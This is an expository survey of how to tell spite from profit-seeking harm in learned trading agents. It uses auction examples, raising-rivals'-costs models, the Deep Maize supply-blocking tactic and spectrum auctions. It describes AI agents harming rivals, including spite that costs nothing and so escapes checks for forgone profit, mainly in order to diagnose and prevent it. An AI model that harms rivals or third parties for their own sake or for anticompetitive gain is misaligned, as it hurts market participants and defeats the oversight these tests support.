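# Distinguishing Instrumental Harm to Rivals from Spite in Learned Trading Agents

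## What separates instrumental harm from spite

A learned trading agent is a computer program that learned through training how to bid in auctions, set prices or trade on an exchange. Some of these agents are reinforcement learners, which try actions, receive a number called the reward, and shift towards the actions that brought more of it. Others run on a large language model, which takes a text description of the market and outputs a bid or a price. Both kinds follow a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does.

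Trading agents cost their competitors money all the time, usually just by winning contracts that the competitors wanted. Cases where an agent seems to go out of its way to hurt a rival are harder to interpret. The agent may do this because the rival's loss brings it profit, which is instrumental harm, or it may give up profit to cause the loss, which is spite. Both kinds of agent can place the same bid. Economists and biologists encountered this problem long before anyone trained a bidding program, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

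### One bid, four reasons

In a first-price sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose each bidder has a private value, which is what the item is worth to that bidder regardless of what the others think of it. The winner's surplus is its value minus the price, and a loser's surplus is zero.

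An agent's best response is the policy that earns it the most given its rivals' policies. Under the second-price rule, bidding one's true value is a best response to anything the rivals do, because a bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. A bid above one's value therefore needs an explanation. If everyone bids truthfully, their policies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each policy is a best response to the others.

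*Asymmetric Spite in Auctions* (Sharma and Sandholm, 2010) uses an example in which an agent with a value of 5 faces a rival with a value of 10. In a variant of this example, the rival bids truthfully and has a value of 10 with probability 0.8 and 7 with probability 0.2. Bids are in whole dollars, and the agent wins ties. If the agent bids its value of 5, it loses and earns nothing.

Instead the agent bids 9. The rival still wins four times in five, but pays 9 rather than 5. The agent wins one time in five and pays 7 for an item it values at 5. On average the overbid costs the agent 0.40 and the rival 3.60.

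Four different agents might place that bid. The first trades on a venue that pays a rebate of 1 dollar to anyone who bids 9 or more, so it makes a net gain of 0.60 dollars. The rival's loss is incidental harm, meaning that it follows from the agent's profitable action but contributes nothing to the profit. If the venue refunded the rival's extra 4 dollars, the agent would earn the same amount.

The second agent gets no rebate, but it will bid against the same rival tomorrow for another lot, worth 6 dollars to the agent and 10 to the rival. The rival has 13 dollars to spend over the two days. If it pays 5 today, it can bid 8 tomorrow, and the agent loses. If the agent's overbid makes it pay 9 today, it can bid only 4 tomorrow, and the agent wins with a surplus of 2. This happens with probability 0.8, so the overbid has an expected gain of 1.60 dollars and costs 0.40. This is instrumental harm,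 a loss to a rival that the agent causes because it raises the agent's own payoff, now or later. If the rival were refunded the extra 4 dollars, it could bid 8 tomorrow after all, and the agent would no longer profit from the overbid.

The third agent receives no rebate and cannot benefit later from the rival's loss. It gives up 0.40 on average and gets only that loss in exchange. If the rival's loss is why it bids 9, the agent is spiteful, meaning that it values a rival's loss for its own sake and will give up some of its own payoff to cause it.

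The fourth agent overbids because it has learned badly, a mistake that second-price auctions make easy. *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions* (Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis, 2003) notes, drawing on earlier work on human bidders, that overbidding hurts the bidder only when the best competing bid falls between the bidder's value and its own bid. In the example, this happens in one auction in five, and an agent that has met few such auctions may not yet have learned that bidding 9 is worse than bidding 5. The fourth agent's accounts look exactly like the third's, so a measured loss of 0.40 cannot establish spite without further evidence.

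Research on intention makes a distinction similar to the one between the first two agents. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention for AI systems so that any intermediate outcome that helps bring about the final goal counts as intended, while an accidental side effect does not. In one of its examples, a robot surgeon operates to save a patient and causes the patient's death without intending it. Lawyers also use a broader notion, indirect intent, which includes side effects that were almost certain to follow. By that standard, the rebate-seeking agent intended its rival's loss too. The narrower notion is better for predicting what an agent will do after the market changes.

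### Harm that costs the agent nothing

If the agent bids 6, it never wins, because the rival never bids below 7. It earns zero, the same as with a bid of 5, but the rival pays 1 dollar more. Costless spite means choosing, among actions that give the agent the same payoff, the one that leaves rivals worse off. A test for forgone profit will find none in this case.

*Auctions and Leaks*, by Fischer, Güth and colleagues, studies auctions in which the second of two bidders may learn the first one's bid before bidding. If that bid exceeds the second bidder's value, it is sensible to lose, and under the second-price rule every losing bid earns zero. The second bidder can bid truthfully, bid just below the first bid to leave the winner almost no profit, or bid the seller's minimum so that the winner pays as little as possible. In the laboratory, people did all three, and about a third behaved consistently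 in every round.

In *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, Kimbrough and Reiss (2012) measured how far people go in harming others when it costs them nothing. They had 48 students take part in 16 auctions each and announced the highest initial bid before collecting final bids, so a student who no longer wanted to win could raise the winner's price without risk. Nearly 70% of the choices were at one of two extremes, either no increase or the largest increase possible without winning. Of the 45 students who had the chance to raise the price, 5 raised it by the maximum every time and 6 never raised it.

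Kimbrough and Reiss argue that indifference does not explain the data. Any losing bid was a weak best response, meaning that no other bid would have earned more, but indifferent bidders should have scattered their bids over the whole range. This is a fair argument about people, but it is weaker for a trained policy, which has to break ties somehow and may always break them in the same direction for reasons unrelated to the rival.

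Developers often train agents by self-play, in which the agent competes against copies of itself, in the hope that the policies will settle near a Nash equilibrium. But an equilibrium can still allow spite, because a loser may be free to choose among many bids that leave its own payoff unchanged. *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan, 2025) therefore defines a spite-free Nash equilibrium, which adds the condition that no agent can keep its own payoff fixed while lowering some rival's payoff and raising nobody's. Truthful bidding in a second-price auction fails that condition, since the loser can always raise its bid towards the winning bid and so increase the price the winner pays.

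### Spite as a motive and spite as a pattern of bidding

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between advanced AI systems, defines spite by motive. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), its researchers Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it has an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences. Because the motivation need only arise under some conditions, the definition covers an agent that is harmless to nearly everyone but values harm to one particular group. It also covers a vengeful agent, which values harming those it believes have wronged it.

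Macé and colleagues distinguish vengefulness from punishment that an agent chooses for its effects. Suppose a trading agent answers every hostile overbid with one of its own. If it does this to discourage the rival, it has no reason to retaliate in the last auction they will share, whereas a vengeful agent retaliates there too. People often seem vengeful in this sense. According to a review of revenge research that Macé and colleagues quote, players of economic games punish partners they know they will never meet again.

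In *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction, treating harm as a means in punishment and as an end in spite. They illustrate it with two animal experiments. Chimpanzees were most likely to remove a partner's access to food after the partner had stolen some. Capuchin monkeys removed a partner's access when the partner had more food, regardless of how the partner got it. The first pattern looks like punishment and the second like spite, though neither shows the animal's motive directly.

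Auction theorists mostly leave motive out of their models. In the model of Morgan and colleagues, a losing bidder suffers a disutility proportional to the winner's surplus, which they say may come from "envy or a shrewd calculation". This disutility drives the bids but does not change the money payoffs. Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham, in *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, justify a similar assumption either by inherent spitefulness or by closed markets, where a competitor's loss today is likely to bring the bidder gains later. Sharma and Sandholm likewise give both a strategic and a psychological source.

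So a "spiteful bidder" in this literature may be either the second or the third agent above. A single number can describe the bids of both. This number, the spite weight λ, is the amount of its own payoff that an agent will give up to reduce a rival's payoff by one unit.

Spite and instrumental harm can be hard to tell apart in real auctions. Aradhye and colleagues describe Israel's 2020 5G spectrum auction, in which the Cellcom group paid 30% more than the Pelephone group for an inferior bundle. Cellcom's chief executive complained publicly that the other bidders had chosen to hurt his company. If they did, their motive may not have been spite, because the bidders also compete for telephone customers, and a rival that has overpaid for its licences may be weaker for years.

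The motive-based definition is the one that matters for predicting what an agent will do next, but motive can't be observed directly in a bid. The behavioural definition is easy to fit to data but doesn't distinguish agents that harm rivals for profit from those that do so out of spite. For a trained program, it helps to reduce motive to something observable, namely whether the policy would still choose the harmful action if the rival's loss no longer contributed to the agent's profit.

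### Payoff, horizon and alternative

Even that question has no answer until someone fixes three things.

One question is how to measure the agent's own payoff. If a developer rewards an agent for its own profit minus the rival's, the overbid in the running example scores −0.40 + 3.60 = +3.20, although it loses money. Rewarding rank creates the same problem, and Sharma and Sandholm mention trading-agent competitions, where entrants may care more about their position than about absolute performance. If the training reward counts as the agent's own payoff, an agent that maximises it perfectly can never make a sacrifice, however much money it loses to hurt others. It is therefore better to define own payoff as monetary profit over the whole period studied. Under that definition, an agent can be spiteful even if its training succeeded, because it was rewarded for rivals' losses.

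Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, describe a human parallel in which apparent spite often lets the punisher equalise or raise its own payoff or status relative to the target. Whether this is selfish or spiteful depends on whether the punisher's relative standing counts as part of its payoff.

Changing the time horizon can reverse whether harm is classified as instrumental or spiteful. Suppose the second agent's example has a third day, on which the rival has a fresh budget. If the rival overpaid on the first day, it bids up the price of a lot that the agent wins on the third, which costs the agent 2.50. This happens with probability 0.8, so the expected cost is 2.00.

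| Period counted | Agent's expected gain from bidding 9 instead of 5 | How the bid looks |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | −0.40 | A sacrifice, possibly spite |
| Days 1 and 2 | +1.20 | Instrumental harm |
| Days 1 to 3 | −0.80 | A sacrifice again, or a miscalculation |

A sacrifice is the payoff an agent gives up by harming a rival, measured against a stated alternative. The 1.60 earned on day 2 is recoupment, which is later profit that the rival's loss or exit makes possible and that repays the sacrifice. The agent therefore looks spiteful if the record ends at day 1 but shrewd once day 2 is included. Even the full record does not prove spite, because the agent may have failed to foresee the retaliation.

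Biologists made this mistake in print. Some animals hold territories larger than they need, and earlier models treated this as spite, since the animal bears fewer young and its neighbours lose space. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, showed that those models had left part of the benefit out of the animal's own account. Harming the neighbours reduces competition, and some of the relief goes to the animal's own offspring. In a well-mixed population of $N$ individuals, with an immediate cost $c$ and a total benefit $b$ from reduced competition, selection favours indiscriminate harm when

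$$-c + \frac{b}{N} > 0.$$

With $c = 2$ and $b = 12$, an animal in a population of 4 gets back 3 and ends up ahead by 1, but in a population of 10 it gets back 1.2 and ends up behind. Patel and colleagues conclude that harm is selfish when the animal inflicting it ends up ahead. Something similar should hold roughly in markets, because each seller collects more of the benefit of weakening another when there are few sellers.

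Whether an overbid looks spiteful also depends on the alternative action it is compared with. Compared with a bid of 5, the overbid of 9 costs the agent 0.40 and takes 3.60 from the rival, or about 11 cents per dollar of harm. But a bid of 6 would have taken 1 dollar from the rival at no cost to the agent. Compared with that bid, the same 0.40 does only 2.60 of additional harm, at about 15 cents per dollar. If an earlier version of the agent bid 11 and won every time, at an average loss of 4.40, then moving to 9 saves the agent 4.00 and leaves the rival 0.80 better off, so by that comparison the bid of 9 is not spiteful. The best response is the natural alternative to use, though it can be laborious to find with learned rivals.

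### What turns on the answer

If the rival has an unlimited budget, overcharging it now no longer weakens it later. The instrumental agent then goes back to bidding 5, while the spiteful agent keeps bidding 9.

The spiteful agent still responds to cost. Suppose it will pay up to 20 cents to take a dollar from the rival, and the chance of meeting the low-value rival rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Raising its bid from 6 to 9 now costs 1 dollar on average and adds 2 dollars of harm, or 50 cents per dollar of harm. The agent therefore lowers its bid to 6, which still hurts the rival but costs the agent nothing. Someone who checked only for losses would wrongly conclude that the agent was no longer spiteful.

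The remedies also differ. Instrumental harm comes from the market's rules, so changing the rules to make it unprofitable should stop it. Retraining the agent to maximise its absolute profit would not help, because it already does that. For spite, Macé and colleagues propose changes to training, such as selecting agents on absolute rather than relative performance and filtering the human or AI demonstrations that agents imitate. They are not confident that these changes would work in a system whose goals have already gone wrong. They also want better tests first, because a useful agent must sometimes punish, and crude attempts to remove spite could remove that ability too.

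Market design can partly protect against spite. *An Externality-Robust Auction* describes a first-price auction with added bonuses that protects each bidder's payoff from manipulation by the others. Spite that costs the spiteful bidder nothing is harder to prevent. Aradhye and colleagues prove that, if truthful bidders must never lose money, the only single-item auctions in which truthful bidding is a spite-free equilibrium are those that offer the item to bidders one at a time, in a fixed order and at preset prices. If the auction must also treat all bidders alike, or must never pass over a higher bid for a lower one, the only remaining design is one that never sells the item.

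## Ways in which hurting a rival can raise an agent's own profit

An agent can profit from a rival's loss by draining the rival's budget before the next auction. Economists have described several other ways, mostly for firms run by people, but the same arithmetic applies to a program.

### Raising rivals' costs

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, consider a market with one large firm and many small ones. The large firm sets the price, and each small firm takes it as given and produces until one more unit would cost as much as it sells for. If the small firms' costs go up, they cut output and some of their customers turn to the large firm, which can then charge more or sell more. The large firm gains if, at its old level of sales, the price it can charge rises by more than its own average cost does.

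Suppose a pricing agent sells on an online marketplace beside many small sellers. At a price of $p$ dollars, customers buy $100 - p$ units a month in total. Each unit costs the agent 20 dollars. The small sellers' first unit also costs 20 dollars and each further unit costs them a dollar more than the last, so together they supply $p - 20$ units. That leaves the agent with sales of

$$(100 - p) - (p - 20) = 120 - 2p.$$

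Its best price is 40 dollars.

The agent also negotiates the delivery rate that every seller on the marketplace pays, and it agrees to an increase of 4 dollars a parcel. It ships each unit in one parcel, while the small sellers need three, so its own cost rises by 4 dollars a unit and theirs by 12.

| | Before the increase | After the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's cost per unit | 20 | 24 |
| Price | 40 | 45 |
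| Agent's sales | 40 | 42 |
| Agent's profit | 800 | 882 |
| Small sellers' sales | 20 | 13 |
| Small sellers' profit | 200 | 84.50 |

The agent could have raised its price by 6 dollars and still sold 40 units, more than covering its cost increase of 4 dollars a unit. If its costs had risen by 8 dollars a unit instead, its profit would have fallen by 78 dollars to 722, and the small sellers' profit by 87.50 to 112.50. Spite or a mistake would then be the more likely explanation for agreeing to the increase.

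The agent does not go through a period of loss in this example. Its profit rises as soon as the small sellers cut back, and none of them has to leave the market. Salop and Scheffman count this among the strategy's main advantages, along with not needing large reserves of cash. A search of the agent's accounts for a month of unusually low profit would therefore not find one.

Compensating the rivals removes the agent's reason to act only if it offsets their higher unit cost. If the marketplace reimbursed the small sellers 12 dollars for every unit they sold, they would return to their old supply, and the agent, still paying the higher delivery rate, would earn only 648. If the marketplace instead sent them a single payment of 115.50 to fully replace their lost profit, the agent would still earn 882, because a fixed payment does not change what the next unit costs them.

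The marketplace example resembles *Pennington*, an American antitrust case. A large coal producer had allegedly induced the miners' union to push up wages across the industry, which hurt the smaller producers more because they relied more on labour. In *Cost-Raising Strategies*, Salop and Scheffman (1986) generalise the model and show that such a strategy is most profitable when rivals use much more of the expensive input per unit than the firm does and customers have few alternatives. They also show that the small firms can end up better off when the cost of their last units rises by more than their average cost, since the price follows the cost of the last units. They regard such cases as closer to collusion than to predation.

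Economists disagree about how often this happens. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Coate and Kleit accept that the theory is valid but find that it does not fit the facts of two well-known cases. They call its practical uses "extremely limited".

### Low prices and punishment

Before the delivery rate changed, the agent could also have tried to drive the small sellers out by cutting its price to 20 dollars. They would sell nothing, and if they had rent or wages to pay, they would eventually close. Meanwhile, the agent would sell 80 units at cost and forgo its usual profit of 800 dollars a month. Once alone in the market, it could charge 60 dollars, sell 40 units and earn 1,600 dollars a month. That is 800 more than usual, so each month of monopoly would make up for one month of the price war.

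This strategy only works if the rivals leave and stay away, and a price of 60 dollars gives them a strong reason to come back. The large firm also loses money faster than its victims because it sells more. A rival that expects the price war to end will try to borrow and wait. Salop and Scheffman review theoretical work that identifies conditions under which the strategy can still make sense. Lenders may be unable to tell a sound victim from a failing one and refuse to lend to either, or the low price may persuade the rival to sell its business cheaply, as Standard Oil's critics alleged. Salop and Scheffman suspect that firms seldom rely on low prices alone. Standard Oil, for instance, allegedly raised what it charged rivals to use its pipelines while it cut the price of refined oil.

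A price war can be profitable even if the target survives, because other firms may see it and decide not to compete with such an aggressive firm. Punishing a rival can also be profitable if it changes that rival's future behaviour. Suppose a rival keeps bidding up lots it does not want, which costs the agent $3 a day. Retaliating once costs the agent $5 and has an even chance of ending the habit. The expected saving is $1.50 a day, so retaliation is worthwhile if the two will meet on at least four more days.

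The rival must also be able to detect the punishment, connect it with its own earlier behavior and change. Some trading programs have fixed policies that ignore earlier auctions, and retaliating against them only loses money. An agent that learned to punish while training against adaptive opponents might still punish such a rival, and would look vengeful to anyone who saw only its bids.

### Buying a scarce input first

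An agent can also raise its rivals' costs by buying an input they need. Salop and Scheffman work out an extreme case in which the buyer has no use for the input. The numbers below come from their formulas, using the marketplace's demand and the agent's original cost of 20 dollars.

Suppose the small sellers need one component for each unit they make, and only 30 components are available each month. The small sellers' costs now start at the price of the component instead of at 20 dollars. If the agent buys no components, they cost 15 dollars each, the small sellers use all 30, and the agent sells 25 units at 45 dollars for a profit of 625. If the agent buys 5 components and throws them away, the component price rises to 20 dollars and the small sellers make only 25 units. The agent then sells 30 units, still at 45 dollars. It earns 750 on them but spends 100 on the components, so its profit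 rises to 650. The small sellers' profit falls from 450 to 312.50.

So an agent that pays 20 dollars for something worthless to it may be making money. Salop and Scheffman suggest comparing the price of an input with the value of what the buyer can produce from it, and they treat a purchase above that value as proof of an intent to raise rivals' costs. That inference is reasonable for a firm with competent managers, but a trained agent might simply have learned to buy too much. In *Anticompetitive Overbuying*, Salop (2006) distinguishes this strategy from predatory bidding, the buyer's counterpart of predatory pricing. As with the delivery rate, raising rivals' costs by overbuying doesn't require rivals to leave the market or the buyer to sacrifice short-term profit.

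Trading programs tried something similar in the 2003 Trading Agent Competition. *Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament*, by Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues, describes a game in which six programs bought components, assembled computers and sold them over 220 simulated days. Suppliers charged more as their capacity filled up, so components were cheapest at the start, at half their base price. During the preliminary rounds, more and more programs placed huge orders on the first day, before anyone knew how many computers customers would want. When demand turned out low, the programs had to sell the surplus at a loss.

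The University of Michigan's program, Deep Maize, responded by asking every supplier for 85,000 units of each component by day 30, about 170 days' worth of production. The suppliers could not deliver that much in time, but they reserved capacity for the order while their offers stood, which left little for the requests they handled next. Deep Maize then accepted only what could arrive by day 30, at most 14,000 units of each component, and rejected the rest. It therefore blocked its rivals without paying for most of what it had reserved, although suppliers gave lower priority to programs that turned down offers. Soon after the midpoint of the first game, someone asked in the tournament's chatroom why they couldn't get hard disks.

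Deep Maize came fourth in its first semifinal heat, before it used blocking, and second in the final, when it did. More surprisingly, its rivals may have gained too. In the second semifinal, programs in the heat with Deep Maize ordered an average of 27,377 units of each component from each supplier at the start and made an average profit of 7.02 million dollars. Programs in the other heat ordered an average of 70,744 units and lost an average of 17.51 million dollars. However, the two heats had different entrants, and when Estelle and colleagues pooled the semifinals and the final, the difference in profit between games with and without blocking was only marginally significant.

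They therefore ran controlled simulations in which variants of Deep Maize, some of which ordered aggressively on the first day, played each other at least 30 times in every combination. Without a blocker, the programs lost an average of $9.59 million each in equilibrium. With a blocker, the programs it blocked made $5.92 million or $7.01 million, depending on which of two equilibria they reached. When every program could choose to block, the equilibrium included blocking with a probability of 0.58.

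Deep Maize blocked large early orders that each of its rivals wanted to place, and on average this raised their profits, because it stopped them from all overbuying at once. In the tournament games with the highest demand, where large early orders would have been profitable, blocking seems to have reduced profits. Whether a blocking order counts as harm therefore depends on what the rivals would have earned without it. The episode shows that the tactic was profitable, but not that a program would learn it through training, because Deep Maize's developers designed it themselves. The tactic was also hard to remove. *An analysis of the 2004 supply chain management Trading Agent Competition* (Kiekintveld, Vorobeychik and Wellman, 2006) reports that the rules had changed by the following year, yet a new way of blocking access to suppliers was pivotal in the finals.

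### Draining a rival's budget

The overbid that weakened a rival for the next day's auction worked because the rival had 13 dollars and no way to get more. With 15 dollars, the rival could pay 9 for the first lot and still bid 6 for the second, which is all the second lot is worth to the agent. The overbid would then cost the agent 40 cents on average and gain it nothing. A credit line would protect the rival in the same way. The overbid also fails if a third bidder wins the second lot, because that bidder gets the benefit instead of the agent.

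*Spiteful Bidding in the Dollar Auction* (Waniek, Nieścieruk and colleagues, 2015) studies an auction in which two bidders compete for a dollar and both must pay their bids. A spiteful bidder faces an opponent that follows the standard optimal strategy and does not suspect spite. When their budgets are equal, a strongly spiteful bidder can almost always make its opponent spend most of its budget, and it still wins the dollar. This bidder wants the harm for its own sake, but an agent that expected to meet the same opponent in a later auction might have good reason to bid the same way.

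Morgan and colleagues cite a 1967 survey of auctions in which Cassady advised buyers to concentrate on the lots they wanted, but said they might also bid on another to make a competitor pay more. They also mention worries that firms would do this to rivals short of cash in auctions of radio spectrum, the frequencies that mobile networks use.

### Spectrum auctions

Many countries have sold spectrum through a combinatorial clock auction. Bidders first say how much spectrum they want as prices rise, and then submit sealed bids for packages of frequencies. The seller picks the combination of bids with the highest total. Each winner pays roughly the extra amount the other bidders would have bid to get the frequencies it won, so a losing bid can set a rival's price.

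Suppose firms A and B compete for two identical blocks, and each bids 10 million for one block. The pair is worth 14 million to either firm. A bids 14 million for it, but B bids 18 million. Each firm wins one block, because that gives the highest total of bids, 20 million. A pays 8 million, the extra amount B bid for a second block, and B pays 4 million, the extra amount A bid for one. If B had bid truthfully, A would also have paid 4 million. B has doubled A's price without raising its own, and it doesn't risk winning both blocks as long as its bid for the pair stays below 20 million. Aradhye and colleagues point out that if the first phase of the auction has already allocated everything, a bidder can guarantee itself the package it chose in that phase. Any further bids it makes can then only raise what others pay.

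Austria's 2013 auction, which raised 2 billion euros in a country of 8 million people, is the best evidence that bids of this kind matter. *Gaming in Combinatorial Clock Auctions* (Janssen and Karamychev, 2013) reproduces part of the regulator's published account of the bidding. The three bidders submitted more than 4,000 sealed bids, and over 65% were for the largest packages allowed, which contained about half of the available frequencies. The regulator judged that such bids had only a marginal chance of winning, and estimated that the auction would have raised about 1 billion euros without them. According to Aradhye and colleagues, Georg Serentschy, who headed the regulator's telecommunications division, attributed the price to the bidders' "consistently offensive strategy".

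Those bids may have been sincere. A firm that won half the spectrum might have left a competitor with too little to operate, which could be worth a great deal to the winner. Janssen and Karamychev note that the value of spectrum depends on how many other firms win some. This would also be instrumental harm, but through exclusion rather than a higher price.

The Swiss auction of 2012 is weaker evidence. Aradhye and colleagues report that Sunrise paid 34% more than Swisscom for an inferior bundle, but that gap alone does not show that anyone bid to hurt Sunrise. In the example above, A would pay twice as much as B even if both blocks really were worth 18 million to B. Budget limits can also create a price gap, because a firm that cannot afford to bid high for large packages does little to raise its rivals' prices.

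The firms' own announcements confirm most of the figures for Israel's 2020 auction. Cellcom Israel put its fee at about 115 million shekels. Partner Communications announced a price of 62.38 million shekels, to be split equally with HOT Mobile, with which it shares a network. Cellcom therefore paid 84% more than those two firms together. Developing Telecoms' *Israel shares out 5G spectrum* gives Cellcom's fee as 33.8 million dollars and Pelephone's as about 26 million, which confirms the 30% gap between them. Telecompaper's *Israeli mobile operators acquire 5G spectrum in tender* (2020) reports that all three network operators received the same amount of spectrum, so if Cellcom's bundle was inferior, it must have been because of the frequencies it got.

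Cellcom's chief executive complained publicly about the auction, and the company challenged it in court, arguing that its design allowed spiteful bidding, but lost the case. Yet Globes' *Cellcom posts NIS 49m second quarter loss* quotes a statement Cellcom released with its second-quarter results, saying it was "very pleased with the results" of the tender. The complaint came from an angry bidder and the statement was for investors, so neither is good evidence of why the other firms bid as they did.

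A phone company can profit when a competitor overpays for its licence, even though the fee is a fixed payment, like the 115.50 dollars in the marketplace example, and does not change the cost of serving another customer. Janssen and Karamychev attribute this to the large sums that winners must still spend on their networks. If investors are wary of lending to a firm that has just paid heavily for spectrum, building its network will cost that firm more. A slower or smaller network should then make it easier for the other firms to win customers. This reason would disappear with perfect capital markets.

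Janssen and Karamychev give a second reason, which concerns managers. Shareholders and senior executives cannot easily tell whether a bidding team did well, so they compare what each firm won and paid. A team that makes its rivals pay more therefore looks better. If this is the only reason for the bids, the firm earns nothing from its rivals' loss. Measured by the firm's profit, the bids are then costless spite, even though the managers had a selfish reason to make them.

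## How spite changes a bid

A phone company that profits when a competitor overpays may bid exactly like a manager who just wants to see it happen. Auction theorists cover both with one utility function, which is the quantity a bidder tries to make as large as possible:

$$U = \text{own payoff} - \lambda \times \text{sum of rivals' payoffs}.$$

The spite weight is λ. A bidder with λ = 0 tries to maximize only its own profit. If λ = 1 and it has a single rival, it tries to maximize only the difference between its profit and the rival's.

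Papers on the subject usually write α instead, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Brandt and colleagues have bidders maximise $(1-\alpha)$ times their own payoff minus $\alpha$ times their rivals' payoffs. Dividing by $1-\alpha$ does not change which bid is best, so

$$\lambda = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

Morgan and colleagues use α for λ itself, as do Sharma and Sandholm, so an α of 0.5 means λ = 0.5 in their papers but λ = 1 in Brandt and colleagues'. *Outperforming the Competition in Multi-Unit Sealed Bid Auctions* (Vetsikas and Jennings, 2007) gives the conversion and also considers contests in which only relative profit counts. An agent that wants to beat the average of its $N-1$ rivals has λ = 1/(N−1), which would be 0.2 for one of the six programs in the supply-chain game that Deep Maize played.

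### Overbidding against a truthful rival

Suppose an agent values an item at 0.5 in a second-price auction. Its only rival bids truthfully, and the rival's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent considers bidding 0.6.

The higher bid changes nothing in the 50% of cases where the rival's value is below 0.5. In another 10%, the rival's value is between 0.5 and 0.6. The agent then wins an auction it would otherwise have lost, pays 0.55 on average and loses 0.05, while the rival misses out on an average surplus of 0.05. In the remaining 40%, the rival's value is above 0.6, so the rival still wins but pays 0.6 instead of 0.5. In expectation, the overbid costs the agent 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 and the rival 0.005 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.045.

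On average, then, the agent pays one ninth of a unit for each unit of harm. But harm gets more expensive as the bid rises:

| Raising the bid | Extra cost to the agent | Extra loss to the rival | Cost per unit of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.11 |
| From 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.43 |
| From 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 1.00 |
| From 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.035 | 0.015 | 2.33 |

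A spiteful agent keeps raising its bid until the next small increase costs more than the harm is worth to it. For an agent with value $v$ and bid $b$, the expected payoffs are

$$\text{own} = \int_0^b (v-r)\,dr = vb - \frac{b^2}{2}, \qquad \text{rival's} = \int_b^1 (r-b)\,dr = \frac{(1-b)^2}{2}.$$

A tiny increase in the bid costs the agent $b - v$ per unit of increase, because it sometimes wins at a price that far above its value. The rival loses $1 - b$, which is the chance that it wins and has to pay the higher price. The best bid therefore satisfies

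$$b - v = \lambda(1-b), \qquad \text{or} \qquad b = \frac{v+\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $v = 0.5$ and $b = 0.6$, this becomes 0.1 = 0.4λ, so λ = 0.25. Using the average cost of harm as the spite weight would give 1/9, which is far too low because an agent with that weight would bid only 0.55.

The overbid shrinks as the agent's value rises. With λ = 0.25, an agent that values the item at 0 bids 0.2, but one that values it at 0.9 bids only 0.92, because a bid that high rarely loses and therefore rarely sets the rival's price. For a general distribution of rival values, the condition becomes $b - v = \lambda(1-F(b))/f(b)$, where $F(b)$ is the chance that the rival's value is below $b$ and $f(b)$ is the density there. The agent overbids less where the rival's values are concentrated, because raising its bid there is more likely to make it win at a price above its own value.

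Morgan and colleagues work through the same auction with λ = 1, where the agent bids halfway between its value and 1. Averaged over all the values it might have, its lead over the rival is 1/12, compared with zero if it bids truthfully. Its profit falls from 1/6 to 1/8, but the rival's falls further, from 1/6 to 1/24, so the agent earns three times as much as its rival. They also argue that overbidding doesn't depend on this particular utility function, since adding almost any smooth dislike of a rival's surplus to ordinary selfish preferences pushes bids up.

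### When every bidder is spiteful

If the rival is as spiteful as the agent, it also bids above its value and sometimes wins at a loss. Outbidding the rival in one of those auctions spares it the loss, which weakens the agent's incentive to overbid. With λ = 0.25, the agent's bid falls from 0.6 to about 0.583.

This is the bid in a symmetric equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in which all the bidders use the same rule. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and with α in Brandt and colleagues' sense, the rule in a second-price auction is

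$$b(v) = \frac{v+\alpha}{1+\alpha} = \frac{(1+\lambda)v+\lambda}{1+2\lambda},$$

and in a first-price auction with $n$ bidders it is

$$b(v) = \frac{(n-1)v}{n-\alpha} = \frac{(n-1)(1+\lambda)v}{n+(n-1)\lambda}.$$

The second-price rule has the same form as the best reply to a truthful rival, with α in place of λ. A bid of 0.6 at a value of 0.5 therefore implies λ = 0.25 if the rival is truthful. If both bidders are in equilibrium, the same bid implies α = 0.25, and so λ = 1/3. Recovering λ from bids therefore requires knowing how the rivals were bidding.

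The second-price bidding rule does not depend on the number of bidders. An agent's exact bid matters only if all but one of its rivals have bid less, because it then either sets the remaining rival's price or beats that rival. Extra bidders make both events rarer in the same proportion. Vetsikas and Jennings find that the rule also stays the same when the seller has several identical items and every winner pays the highest losing bid. If the other bidders follow the equilibrium, a spiteful bidder does not benefit from buying a second item that it can't use just to keep it from them.

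In a first-price auction, a losing bid doesn't affect what the winner pays, so spite changes an agent's bid only by making it more eager to win and deny a rival a profitable purchase. With two bidders, a selfish agent bids half its value and an agent with λ = 1 bids two thirds. In equilibrium, no agent bids above its value, however spiteful it is. Spite has less effect when there are more bidders, because competition has already pushed bids close to values. With ten bidders, raising λ from 0 to 1 raises the bid only from 90% to about 95% of value. Morgan and colleagues show that risk-averse bidders would behave identically, so first-price bids alone can't establish that an agent is spiteful.

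The seller benefits when bidders are spiteful. The table shows equilibrium bids for a bidder who values the item at 0.5 and the seller's average revenue from two bidders, calculated from Morgan and colleagues' formulas.

| Spite weight λ | Second-price bid | First-price bid | Second-price revenue | First-price revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.25 | 0.583 | 0.278 | 0.444 | 0.370 |
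| 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.556 | 0.444 |
| No concern for own payoff | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

With λ = 0.25 in the second-price auction, each bidder earns 0.111 on average, a third less than if both were selfish. The higher-value bidder still wins, but sometimes pays more than its value. For example, if the values are 0.5 and 0.45, the winner pays about 0.54.

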